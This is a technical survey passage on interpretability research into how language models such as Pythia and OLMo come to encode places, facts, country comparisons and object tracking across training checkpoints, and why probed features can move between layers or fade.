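Most of the networks described so far learned from artificial data whose rules the experimenters knew. Ordinary text also describes a world, with places, dates and objects that people move, and a language model may come to encode some of it. Training a large language model is too expensive for most researchers, so to study how this happens they depend on checkpoints that developers publish. The Pythia and OLMo model families come with many checkpoints and public training data. Researchers have used them often, but rarely to look for representations of world states.

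### Which checkpoints exist

The research group EleutherAI released Pythia specifically for studies of training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained once on the Pile and once on a copy of it without near-duplicate documents. Each run lasted 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, or 300 billion tokens in total. Every model has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. The release also includes tools that rebuild each batch, so researchers can count how often a name had appeared in a model's training data by any given step.

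OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, has gone through several generations. Its training runs are much longer than Pythia's, up to about 5 trillion tokens for OLMo-2 32B, but its published checkpoints begin later in training.

| Model | First checkpoint after step 0 | Tokens seen by then |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | Step 1 | 2 million |
| OLMo 1B (2024) | Step 1,000 | 2 billion |
| OLMo-2 1B | Step 1,000 | 3 billion |
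| OLMo-2 13B and 32B | Step 1,000 | 9 billion |
| OLMoE | Step 5,000 | 20 billion |

The OLMo-2 entries follow Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. *Learning to Read Out* instead describes the OLMo-2 series as starting before step 1,000, so the list of checkpoints needs checking before a new study begins. According to its survey of other models, Olmo 3, the next generation, has no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000.

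Pythia changes in at least two ways during that missing stretch. Its reliance on single-token and pair statistics peaks between steps 64 and 256, before the models have seen 0.6 billion tokens. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities models gave to "books." and "book." after openings such as "I love". In Pythia, these probabilities began to change by about 100 million tokens. The researchers could not locate the same turning point in Olmo 3 because no checkpoint was early enough.

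Pythia also has no saved checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, which is unfortunate because probes for several properties of language start to improve around step 1,000 in the repeated Pythia runs.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* used a separate release of 37 early OLMo-2 1B checkpoints, saved every thousand steps from 0 to 36,000. A probe for morally loaded words first succeeded at step 1,000, the first checkpoint after the untrained network, so the true onset could lie anywhere in the first 1,000 steps. By step 4,000 the probe's average accuracy was about 95%, and it hardly changed over the remaining 32,000 steps.

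The study looked for further development after that point by adding random noise to the activations and recording how much it took to push accuracy below 60%. It took 7 to 15 times as much noise in late layers as in early ones, and the amount kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off. But activations in late layers are about eight times larger, so the same noise disturbs them less. Correcting for size reduced the ratio to about 2 and removed most of the later change. Noise tests of a world-state probe would need the same correction.

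Step numbers are a poor basis for comparing Pythia and OLMo because their batch sizes differ. Token counts are better, at least within Pythia. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found that Pythia models of different sizes tend to develop a given ability after about the same number of tokens.

### Places, dates and spatial relations

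The best-known evidence that language models encode a map comes from fully trained models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted linear probes to Llama-2 models. The probes could read the locations of places in the world, the United States and New York City, as well as the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines. The results held up when the wording of the prompt changed. Some individual neurons also tracked location or date.

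A brief literature search found no study that repeated these probes across the checkpoints of Pythia or OLMo. The closest work compares fully trained models of different sizes. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) prompted models with "Where is X in the world?" for 39,504 places and used ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude from the activations at the place name. Even for tiny models, the predictions formed a recognisable world map, and accuracy rose steadily with model size.

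Comparing models of different sizes can't replace comparing checkpoints from different points in training. The smallest Pythia model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens as the largest, so its rough map shows what a small network can store but is little evidence of what a large one has learned after 10 billion tokens.

Larger models also have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more dimensions to fit. Godey and colleagues tried to control for this by joining each vector to a copy of itself, which did not improve the scores. This is a weak control because the copy adds no new directions. An untrained network of each size would be a better control, and its score would also serve as the baseline for a study of training. That baseline may be well above zero, because many place names contain clues to their location, such as "San" or "-shire", which a probe could use even if the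 network had learned no geography.

The probes were more accurate for places in countries that the Pile mentions often, although the correlation was mild and not significant in the smallest model. Because mentions accumulate during training, places in these countries might also become readable earlier. If so, a training curve averaged over the whole world would blur together onsets that occur at different times, as an average over seeds does.

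Relations such as "above" and "left of" have received even less attention. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) studied a finished 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model, so "emerge" in the title does not refer to training time. Linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly from sentences like "The cup is above the table", but a probe only has to detect the word "above" to do this. A stricter test would probe for a relation that follows from two sentences but is stated in neither.

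### When facts become linear

The most direct internal evidence from OLMo concerns facts, such as which city is a country's capital. Like a city's coordinates, these facts stay the same throughout a text, so they are part of the world's fixed background rather than a state the model has to update.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined 24 kinds of fact at eight checkpoints of first-generation OLMo models, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For each kind, they tested whether a single linear map could replace the model's own calculation. If s is the activation vector for the subject ("Miles Davis") in a middle layer, and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"), the approximation is

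o ≈ βWs + b

The matrix W records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly, averaged over eight examples. The vector b is a constant, and β is a scaling factor chosen separately for each kind of fact. The map is computed from the model's own response to these changes, rather than fitted to the right answers as a probe is.

Merullo and colleagues scored the map mainly by intervention. They used it to edit the vector for one subject so that the model should name another subject's object, for example "guitar" for Miles Davis, and counted how often the edit worked. They preferred this to checking whether the map and the model made the same prediction, because early checkpoints often give the same answer to everything, which makes agreement easy to achieve.

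The edits worked best for facts whose subject and object often appear in the same training sequence. Success had a correlation of 0.82 with the number of these co-occurrences, compared with 0.66 for mentions of the subject and 0.59 for mentions of the object. Average success exceeded 90% once the pairs of a given kind had co-occurred about 1,000 times each for OLMo-7B, 4,000 for OLMo-1B, and 2,000 for GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model with no usable series of checkpoints. The link between co-occurrence and success held at both early and late checkpoints.

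If the co-occurrences are spread evenly through the data, the threshold for OLMo-7B translates into very different onsets.

| Average co-occurrences in 2 trillion tokens | Tokens needed to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20 billion |
| 10,000 | 200 billion |
| 1,000 | 2 trillion |
| 21 | Not reached |

The last row is a real case, the constellation a star belongs to. The first row shows a limit of the study, because facts as common as those would pass the threshold before the earliest checkpoint. Some kinds of fact already had a reliable linear form at 41 billion tokens, and these data cannot show whether that form developed gradually or suddenly.

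The threshold is also an average over all the pairs of one kind, so it does not imply that the model learns any particular fact at its thousandth appearance. The study did not change the frequencies, so common facts may be easier to learn for another reason, such as appearing in simpler sentences.

Accuracy and the linear form did not always develop together. For the country a food comes from, the edits worked 65% of the time at one point in training when the model answered only 42% of questions correctly, though this gap later closed. For constellations, OLMo-7B answered 84% of questions correctly, but the edits worked only 44% of the time, so the model probably retrieves many of these facts in a way that one linear map does not capture.

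Biderman and colleagues found a frequency effect in Pythia's answers, but much later in training. After step 65,000, or about 136 billion tokens, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters started to do better on tasks whose terms were common in the training data. Smaller models mostly did not. This is behavioural evidence from different models and tasks, so it cannot be used to date the internal effect that Merullo and colleagues measured.

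### Which country is larger?

Chan and colleagues provide the most detailed behavioural evidence on world knowledge across OLMo-2 checkpoints. They tested 26 checkpoints of each of four model sizes on nine comparisons between two entities, such as the areas of two countries or the birth years of two people. They asked each comparison in both directions (which is larger, which is smaller).

A model can often answer such a question without knowing the values. France appears in the training data about three times as often as Brazil, although Brazil is 15 times larger. A model that picks the more familiar name, or always picks the first one, will answer France when asked "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?"

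To tell these strategies apart, Chan and colleagues fitted a regression at each checkpoint that predicts the model's choice, whether or not that choice is right:

P(model picks A) = σ(w₀ + w₁ ln(mentions of A / mentions of B) + w₂ ln(value of A / value of B))

Here σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, and the mentions are those the model has been trained on so far. Every pair appears in both orders, so w₀ captures a preference for the first or second name. A strategy's importance is how many percentage points the regression's accuracy falls when that strategy's term is left out.

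Models of all four sizes relied on frequency at the earliest checkpoint and on position at later ones. Only the two largest went on to use the true values. The table gives the results for country area.

| Model | Accuracy at first checkpoint | Accuracy at last checkpoint | True values take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 60% | 61% | Never |
| OLMo-2 7B | 65% | 65% | Never |
| OLMo-2 13B | 67% | 74% | About 1 trillion tokens |
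| OLMo-2 32B | 56% | 85% | About 400 billion tokens |

Accuracy alone would have been misleading, because frequently mentioned countries tend to be large, so choosing the familiar name is right more often than not. The 13B model's accuracy fell from 68% after 17 billion tokens to 54% after 26 billion, as it shifted to choosing by position. Dating the ability by the first score clearly above 50% would have placed it at the first checkpoint, about a hundred times too early.

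In the 32B model, frequency was the most important term at the first checkpoint for 15 of the 18 questions. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the familiar name is usually wrong, so the preference for familiar names does not reflect partial knowledge of the answer. To study training before the first public checkpoint, Chan and colleagues retrained OLMo-2 1B from scratch for 1,000 steps. Frequency was already the most important term at step 200 for seven of the nine comparisons.

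They also tested what causes the phases, using models with 163 million parameters and three seeds for each setting. When they selected text in which all countries appeared about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker and the model learned to compare areas sooner. They also tried adding example comparisons to the text. When these made up 0.01% of the data, the model stayed in the position phase. At 0.1% it went through all three phases, and at 1% it skipped the position phase. It also learned to compare pairs of countries left out of the examples, so it had not just memorised the answers.

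These experiments show that the data can determine the phases in small models, but the evidence for the large OLMo-2 models is only observational. The effects of frequency and area are also hard to separate in the regression, because the two are correlated (r = 0.62 on logarithmic scales). When one term is left out, the other can partly make up for it, so both may look less important than they are.

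More importantly for the question of world states, the study examined only the models' outputs. The 32B model started to use areas after about 400 billion tokens, but it may have encoded them much earlier without being able to compare them. The 1B model may encode areas and never use them for this task.

### Keeping track of objects

Text also describes situations that change, such as someone moving a key from a drawer to a box. The key's location is a world state in the full sense because the model must infer it from the sequence of events.

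In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) tested entity tracking with short stories in which characters carry up to four objects between locations. They checked whether a model gave the right final location a higher probability than a wrong one. Accuracy in Pythia rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion, and the 410-million-parameter model already matched people, who scored 79.3% on an equivalent task. Models could still track the objects when invented words replaced their names.

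"Emerges" here again refers to model size. All the models were fully trained, and the literature search found no study that used behavioural tests or probes to measure entity tracking during pretraining. We therefore don't know whether the ability appears suddenly in Pythia or OLMo, or how many training tokens it takes.

Researchers must also decide what to probe for. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied finished CodeLlama, Llama and Gemma models as they read texts about seven boxes. Each text lists the contents of each box, describes objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". They fitted linear probes to the models' activations at the final word.

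| What the probe predicts | Accuracy in CodeLlama-13B | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which box each mentioned object is in | Below 30% | About 12% |
| Whether each mentioned object is in the box asked about | Near 90% | About 50% |

The models therefore seem not to keep a running record of all the boxes. When the question makes clear which box matters, they gather the relevant information from earlier in the text. Tang and colleagues also found no sign that the layers apply the changes one after another. When an object is removed, the model instead attaches a tag to it that suppresses its name in the answer. This shortcut causes errors that a true record of the boxes would avoid.

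This is quite different from Othello-GPT and the shuffle-tracking networks, which encode the full state at every step. Tang and colleagues suggest that step-by-step tracking is less necessary when the text names the objects, since the model can retrieve the names from earlier in the text.

What the probe is trained to predict could determine the result of a checkpoint study. A probe for all seven boxes might stay near its baseline throughout training, even as the model learned to answer correctly. A probe for the box in the question would be more likely to show the change, but only at or after the word that identifies the box. Both would need a baseline based on which objects the text mentions, because probes could also decode that very accurately.

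### Three phases in the overall geometry

Some researchers have measured how the activations as a whole change during training, without choosing a feature in advance. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, recorded the last layer's vector at the end of each of about 10,000 pieces of web text. They then calculated how the variance of these vectors is divided among perpendicular directions. If direction i holds a share pᵢ of the total, the effective rank is

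exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank is 4 when four directions hold equal shares of the variance, and 1.2 when one holds 97% and the other three hold 1% each. The measure counts directions but gives little weight to those with little variance.

In both Pythia and OLMo-2, the effective rank went through three phases while the loss fell almost steadily.

1. It dropped quickly while the learning rate was still warming up. The models' outputs at this stage were repetitive and ignored the context, which fits the nearly parallel hidden states that Gopalani and Hu found early in Pythia's training.
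2. It then grew two- to threefold. Over the same period, the models' predictions came to agree more closely with the frequencies of short runs of tokens in the training data.
3. It shrank again as variance became concentrated in fewer directions. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came in this phase.

The later part of the OLMo-2 7B run showed signs of further expansion and contraction. The same three phases appeared in the middle layers and in models with as few as 160 million parameters.

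Effective rank can't establish whether the third phase is when a model organises its knowledge of the world, because it doesn't identify what any direction encodes. A world-state feature may also be too small to change the effective rank noticeably. For example, if the effective rank is 100 and the model develops a perfectly readable feature in a new direction that holds 0.1% of the variance, the effective rank rises only to 100.3.

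Effective rank can also fall while a linear probe can still read everything it could before. For example, if 100 directions hold equal shares of the variance and one of them grows until it holds half, the effective rank falls from 100 to 20.

An experiment by Li, Agrawal and colleagues on the finished Pythia-1B shows that the directions that affect effective rank most were not the ones the model depended on to answer a set of science questions. Removing the ten directions with the most variance barely changed its accuracy, from 83.8% to 84.9%, while keeping only those ten reduced it to 22.5%.

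Li, Agrawal and colleagues also reproduced the three phases in a simple linear model that sorts inputs into classes. The phases required only that some classes be more common than others and that there be fewer dimensions than classes. This model has no hidden world to represent, so the phases in language models could come largely from uneven token frequencies. The researchers describe their findings on language models as primarily correlational.

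Counting dimensions was more informative for the network trained on five parallel hidden processes because theory predicted a different number for each kind of encoding, whereas nobody has a comparable prediction for web text.

A similar problem affects the claim by Shirin Abkenar and colleagues that models learn word forms before meanings. They estimated when a model learned a word's meaning by measuring how closely the word's vector resembled its final version. In Pythia, this similarity began to rise well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion. But a word's vector can encode the right distinctions long before it points in its final direction, for the same reason that a frozen probe can fail on an earlier checkpoint.

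### What nobody has measured yet

The table separates the studies by kind of evidence and by whether they followed training.

| Study | Subject | Evidence | Across checkpoints? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Places and dates | Internal | No |
| Godey and colleagues | Places | Internal | No, across sizes |
| Tehenan and colleagues | Spatial relations | Internal | No |
| Tang and colleagues | Moving objects | Internal | No |
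| Drożdż and Heilbron | Moving objects | Behavioural | No, across sizes |
| Chan and colleagues | Comparisons of known values | Behavioural | Yes, 26 per model |
| Merullo and colleagues | Fixed facts | Internal, with interventions | Yes, 8 per model |
| Li, Agrawal and colleagues | Overall geometry | Internal | Yes |

None of them followed the internal encoding of a changing situation through training, and none did so for coordinates or dates. As far as the literature search could establish, these questions are still open:

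- After how many tokens can a probe read a city's location better than it could from the name alone?
- Do rough regions become readable before exact coordinates, as rough position did in the taxi network?
- Does a model encode the areas of countries before it can compare them?
- Does the ability to track objects develop gradually, and does the encoding of the relevant box develop before the correct answers?
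- At what point do interventions on any of these encodings begin to change the output?

The public checkpoints are enough for a first attempt at all five. Pythia is better for studying onsets because its early checkpoints are close together and include the untrained network. Godey and colleagues' place names would work unchanged at every checkpoint. Comparing the repeated runs of the smaller models could show how much the onset varies between seeds.

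OLMo-2 is better suited to the question about areas, because its larger models do learn to compare them. Researchers could run a linear probe for area on the same 26 checkpoints that Chan and colleagues used, with each country's number of mentions as the baseline. If area became readable in the 32B model long before 400 billion tokens, the delay in its answers was probably due to slowness in learning to compare areas. If area became readable only around that point, the model may not have known the areas earlier.

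## Movement between layers and late fading

When a probe score falls late in training, the network may have lost the feature or only moved it to another layer. Most training curves follow a single layer. A probe at layer 4 can read only what the first four layers have written, so if the network starts to compute the feature at layer 6 instead, the layer-4 score falls even though the finished network still has the feature. The score can also fall when the feature moves to an earlier layer, if the layers between there and the probe begin to cancel or transform it.

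### A grid of layers and checkpoints

The scores in this table are invented. They stand for fresh linear probes with a floor of 0.60.

| Layer | Step 2,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Best layer | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

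Layer 4's score peaks at step 10,000 and then loses three quarters of its lead over the floor, while the best score over all layers rises at every checkpoint. Researchers who followed only layer 4 would report that the feature faded. If they followed only layer 8, the best layer of the finished network, they would see no fading but would conclude that the feature formed later than it did.

Using the best layer's score, as in the bottom row, tends to overstate performance because it picks the highest of many noisy scores. With 24 equally good layers and independent errors of 1 point each, the best would look about 2 points better than it is, so experimenters should choose the layer on one set of inputs and score it on another. The best single layer also misses an encoding spread over several layers, like the one in the RRXOR network. Detecting that kind of encoding requires a probe on all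 the layers joined together. Features can also move between token positions, so a complete search covers positions as well as layers.

Testing every layer at each checkpoint takes many probes. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed two Pythia models for 12 properties of words and sentences at every layer and 19 checkpoints. They also used a control task for each property and three seeds, so the 16-layer model alone required about 22,000 probes.

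### Layer-by-checkpoint results

*The Birth of Knowledge* studies training time and depth separately in Pythia-12B. It tracks features in one layer across 25 checkpoints, using a sparse autoencoder trained on the last checkpoint, and compares all 36 layers only in the finished model.

The inputs were exam questions, and the features had labels such as "Economic Growth Factors". Fewer than 3% of the features were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were active at the end. The share of active features fell by 31.8 percentage points from step 20,000 to step 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps.

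This dip is weak evidence that the model lost anything. Like a frozen probe, an autoencoder trained on the last checkpoint can miss rotated features. The autoencoder also kept only the strongest feature for each question, so a shift shared by all the activations could have made many questions share the same few features.

In the finished model, features from the first few layers mostly became inactive in the middle layers and partly returned in the final ones. A probe at a middle layer could miss features that the model still carries in some form.

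Wang and colleagues' grid shows less fading. Selectivity, which measures how much better probes do on real labels than on random ones, mostly kept rising or levelled off. But the layers changed at different times. In Pythia-1B, the probe for token frequency improved fastest between steps 32 and 64 in five layers, and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight. The average step of fastest improvement across the whole model falls between these two periods, when few layers were improving fastest.

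Pythia-1B's predictions came closest to plain token frequencies at step 128 and then moved away from them, but Wang and colleagues could still read the frequencies from the model's activations later. A change in behaviour is therefore not enough to show that a representation has gone.

Their other measure, Concept Energy, concerns the pull of the training signal. It starts from the share of the squared gradient that lies in the directions a probe uses:

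share = Σ ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ ‖g‖²

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, and the columns of U are k perpendicular directions taken from the probe. On average, k random directions in a d-dimensional space would capture a share of k/d. Concept Energy is the base-2 logarithm of share ÷ (k/d), minus the same quantity for a probe trained on random labels. For most of the grammatical and semantic properties, Concept Energy peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 and then declined, though the properties stayed readable. Evidently, a feature can persist after the loss has become less sensitive to it.

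New knowledge may also spread towards the input. Kendiukhov describes research in which models continued training on new facts. The middle and deep layers first learned to extract a fact about a subject, and the lower layers enriched their representations later. Probing a low layer would therefore make such knowledge seem to form later than it did.

### Following features with crosscoders

All these probes test for features the experimenter chose. Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, but *Learning to Read Out* warns that dictionaries fitted separately to each checkpoint are hard to match reliably, because dictionaries trained from different seeds learn partly different features.

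A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning one dictionary for many checkpoints. If aₜ(x) is the activation vector at checkpoint t for input x, the crosscoder calculates

f(x) = σ(Σ Eₜ aₜ(x) + b)

âₜ(x) = Dₜ f(x) + cₜ

The first line combines the activations from all checkpoints into one sparse list of feature strengths, and σ sets most of them to zero. The second rebuilds each checkpoint's activations from that list. Each feature therefore has one strength per input but a separate vector in Dₜ for each checkpoint. The vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint, and its direction shows where the network encodes the feature.

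Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this method to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B and found two main groups of features.

- **Features present from the start.** These exist in the untrained network, drop and recover around step 128, and then gradually decay.
- **Features that emerge.** Most begin to form around step 1,000, some gradually and others abruptly. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that detect repeated patterns mostly between 10,000 and 100,000.

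Most of the emergent features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is stronger evidence of persistence than the percentage suggests, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, and a feature that first appears at that step can be present in at most 66% of them.

Around step 1,000, the directions of most features changed so much that the new ones were nearly perpendicular to the old. They rotated more slowly after that, and at the end of training they still resembled the directions from just after the change. Many features were only starting to form at step 1,000, so their directions before then may have been mostly noise. Either way, a probe fitted at the end of training and kept fixed would be unreliable on checkpoints from the first 1,000 steps.

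A feature can also fade because another takes over its function. In sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", three features that mark the phrase between subject and verb were each the largest contributor to the choice of verb at different points in training. Tracking only one of them would have wrongly suggested that the model was losing its ability to mark that phrase.

Ge and colleagues applied the crosscoder to one middle layer per model, so a feature that moved to another layer would look like one that disappeared. The crosscoder also uses the same feature strengths for all checkpoints, so if the network gradually changes which inputs a feature responds to, it may record the change as one feature disappearing and another appearing. The computing time also rises with the number of checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares only two or three checkpoints at once, which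 takes about 6 or 12 hours on a single processor.

### In-context learning that fades

The best-documented cases of a network losing something it learned during training involve ways of solving a task. The cases below show that a network can develop a useful method and later lose it while its training loss keeps falling. No probe tracked a hidden board, map or belief in these cases, so they are not examples of a world state fading.

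In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained 12-layer networks on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by one image to label. In every sequence, some of the eight showed the same character as the last image, and each character kept the same label throughout training. A network could therefore label the last image by copying the label of a matching image, which is in-context learning, or by memorising the character's label in its weights.

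To tell these strategies apart, they replaced the labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random in each sequence. Only copying from the context gives more than 50% accuracy on this test. Accuracy rose and then declined, although the training loss was still falling. Most of these runs lasted 50 million steps. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so its results showed only the rise.

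Adding layers did not reliably prevent the decline. The decline was slower when there were more characters to learn, and a penalty on large weights stopped it for as long as the experiments ran.

### Competition between mechanisms

In-context learning declined more slowly in networks with a wider residual stream. But when the data allowed only one strategy, extra width consistently helped memorisation and not in-context learning. Singh and colleagues infer that the two strategies compete for space in the residual stream, and that a wider stream reduces the conflict.

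Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, located the conflict in a two-layer network without MLPs. Each sequence had two labelled images of characters, followed by one to label. The network ended up with a hybrid strategy. It retrieved the character's label from training, searched the context for that label, and copied it from wherever it appeared.

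They showed that the change took place in the first layer by exchanging weights between checkpoints. Giving every checkpoint the finished network's second layer left its behaviour almost the same, except at the very start of training. Freezing the first layer at some point in training stopped any later change in behaviour. The first-layer heads had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. The second-layer heads that had served in-context learning remained in use, but with different inputs.

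The two strategies also help each other. When trained on data that required in-context learning, the network made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly when given a second layer from a network that had ended up using the hybrid strategy. So in-context learning may appear early because it shares parts with the slower strategy that later replaces it.

A small model reproduces this rise and fall:

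loss = (E₁ + μ) · E₂ + α · |a|² · |d|²

E₁ is the error of in-context learning, which depends on vectors a, b and c. E₂ is the error of the hybrid, which depends on d, b and c. The vectors b and c represent the second layer, and a and d represent the two competing uses of the first. Because d has more dimensions than a, it takes longer to learn, so E₁ falls first. But μ is positive, so the loss can reach zero only when E₂ does. The last term then penalises keeping both a and d, and a shrinks back to zero.

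If μ is zero, the faster strategy should last. Singh and colleagues tested this by making the matching image in the context identical to the one to be labelled, which makes copying more reliable. In-context learning then persisted. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues use a simplified model that switches between in-context and in-weight prediction, and they also trace the rise and disappearance of in-context learning to properties of the training data.

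### Accuracy against complexity

The second proposed cause is that a network first finds a simple solution and later moves to a more complex one that predicts better. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Their networks infer a hidden vector from pairs of inputs and outputs. With a moderate variety of vectors in the training data, the networks first behave like ridge regression, which also works for new vectors, and later specialise in the vectors they were trained on.

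The explanation comes from Bayesian statistics, where the preferred solution after n examples is roughly the one with the lowest value of

n · L + λ · ln n

L is the average loss and λ the local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity introduced earlier. The first term grows faster than the second, so the formula can favour a simple solution at first and a more complex one with lower loss later. If the specialised solution's loss is 0.001 nats lower and its λ is 10 higher, the formula starts to favour it at about 117,000 examples. Gradient training does not follow this rule exactly, so the formula is an analogy for what happens over training steps.

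The two causes are compatible, since competition explains why a network does not keep both solutions and the trade-off explains why the later one remains. If smaller weights mean a simpler solution, the effect of the weight penalty in the 2023 experiments also fits this account, because the penalty favoured the strategy that would otherwise have faded.

### Four explanations of a falling score

Experimenters should check that a fall lasts before looking for its cause. In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) counted the attention heads that copy information from far back in the text at 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. The count was 112 at step 700,000, but 300 to 400 on either side of it. A study that ended at step 700,000 would have reported a loss that didn't last.

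If the fall does last on the same test inputs, there are four main explanations.

| Explanation | What restores the score | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | A fresh probe at another layer or position, or on all layers joined | Another part of the grid rises |
| Rotation or nonlinearity | A fresh linear probe at the same layer for rotation; a nonlinear one for nonlinearity | The other layers need not change |
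| A slightly different encoding | Nothing restores it fully | The score levels off well above its floor, with the same errors at each checkpoint |
| True loss | Nothing | The score approaches its floor, and the network fails on inputs that require the feature |

The nonlinear probe's score counts only if it beats the same probe trained on the raw inputs, such as the list of Othello moves.

Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the late rise in his long Mess3 run comes from the network converging to a slightly different encoding. The pattern of errors distinguishes this from a true loss of information. Suppose a regression probe reads a probability that is really 0.9 on one input and 0.1 on another. If the information is disappearing, both readings drift towards the average. If the network is settling on a different encoding, the readings might stay at 0.86 and 0.15 from one checkpoint to the next,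 even with a new probe each time.

Experimenters can't tell from the total training loss whether a model has truly lost a feature, since the training loss kept falling while in-context learning disappeared. They need inputs that the model can get right only by using the feature, like the sequences with random labels. In Othello, these could be positions where a single flipped disc decides whether a move is legal.

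They also need interventions, because much of what changes in a network's activations may not affect its output. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, split the activations of seven language models into components and searched for a small set that preserved the predictions. At the typical checkpoint and layer, 6.6% of the components kept accuracy within about 1 percentage point, although the activations rebuilt from them missed 96% of the original variance. Changes in the other 93% could therefore lower a probe score with almost no effect on the output.

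The best explanation is that the network has actually lost the feature if editing it changed the output at the earlier checkpoint but has no effect at any layer or position in the later one, and the network also fails on inputs that require the feature. Swapping weights between the two checkpoints, one layer at a time, can then show which layer stopped contributing.
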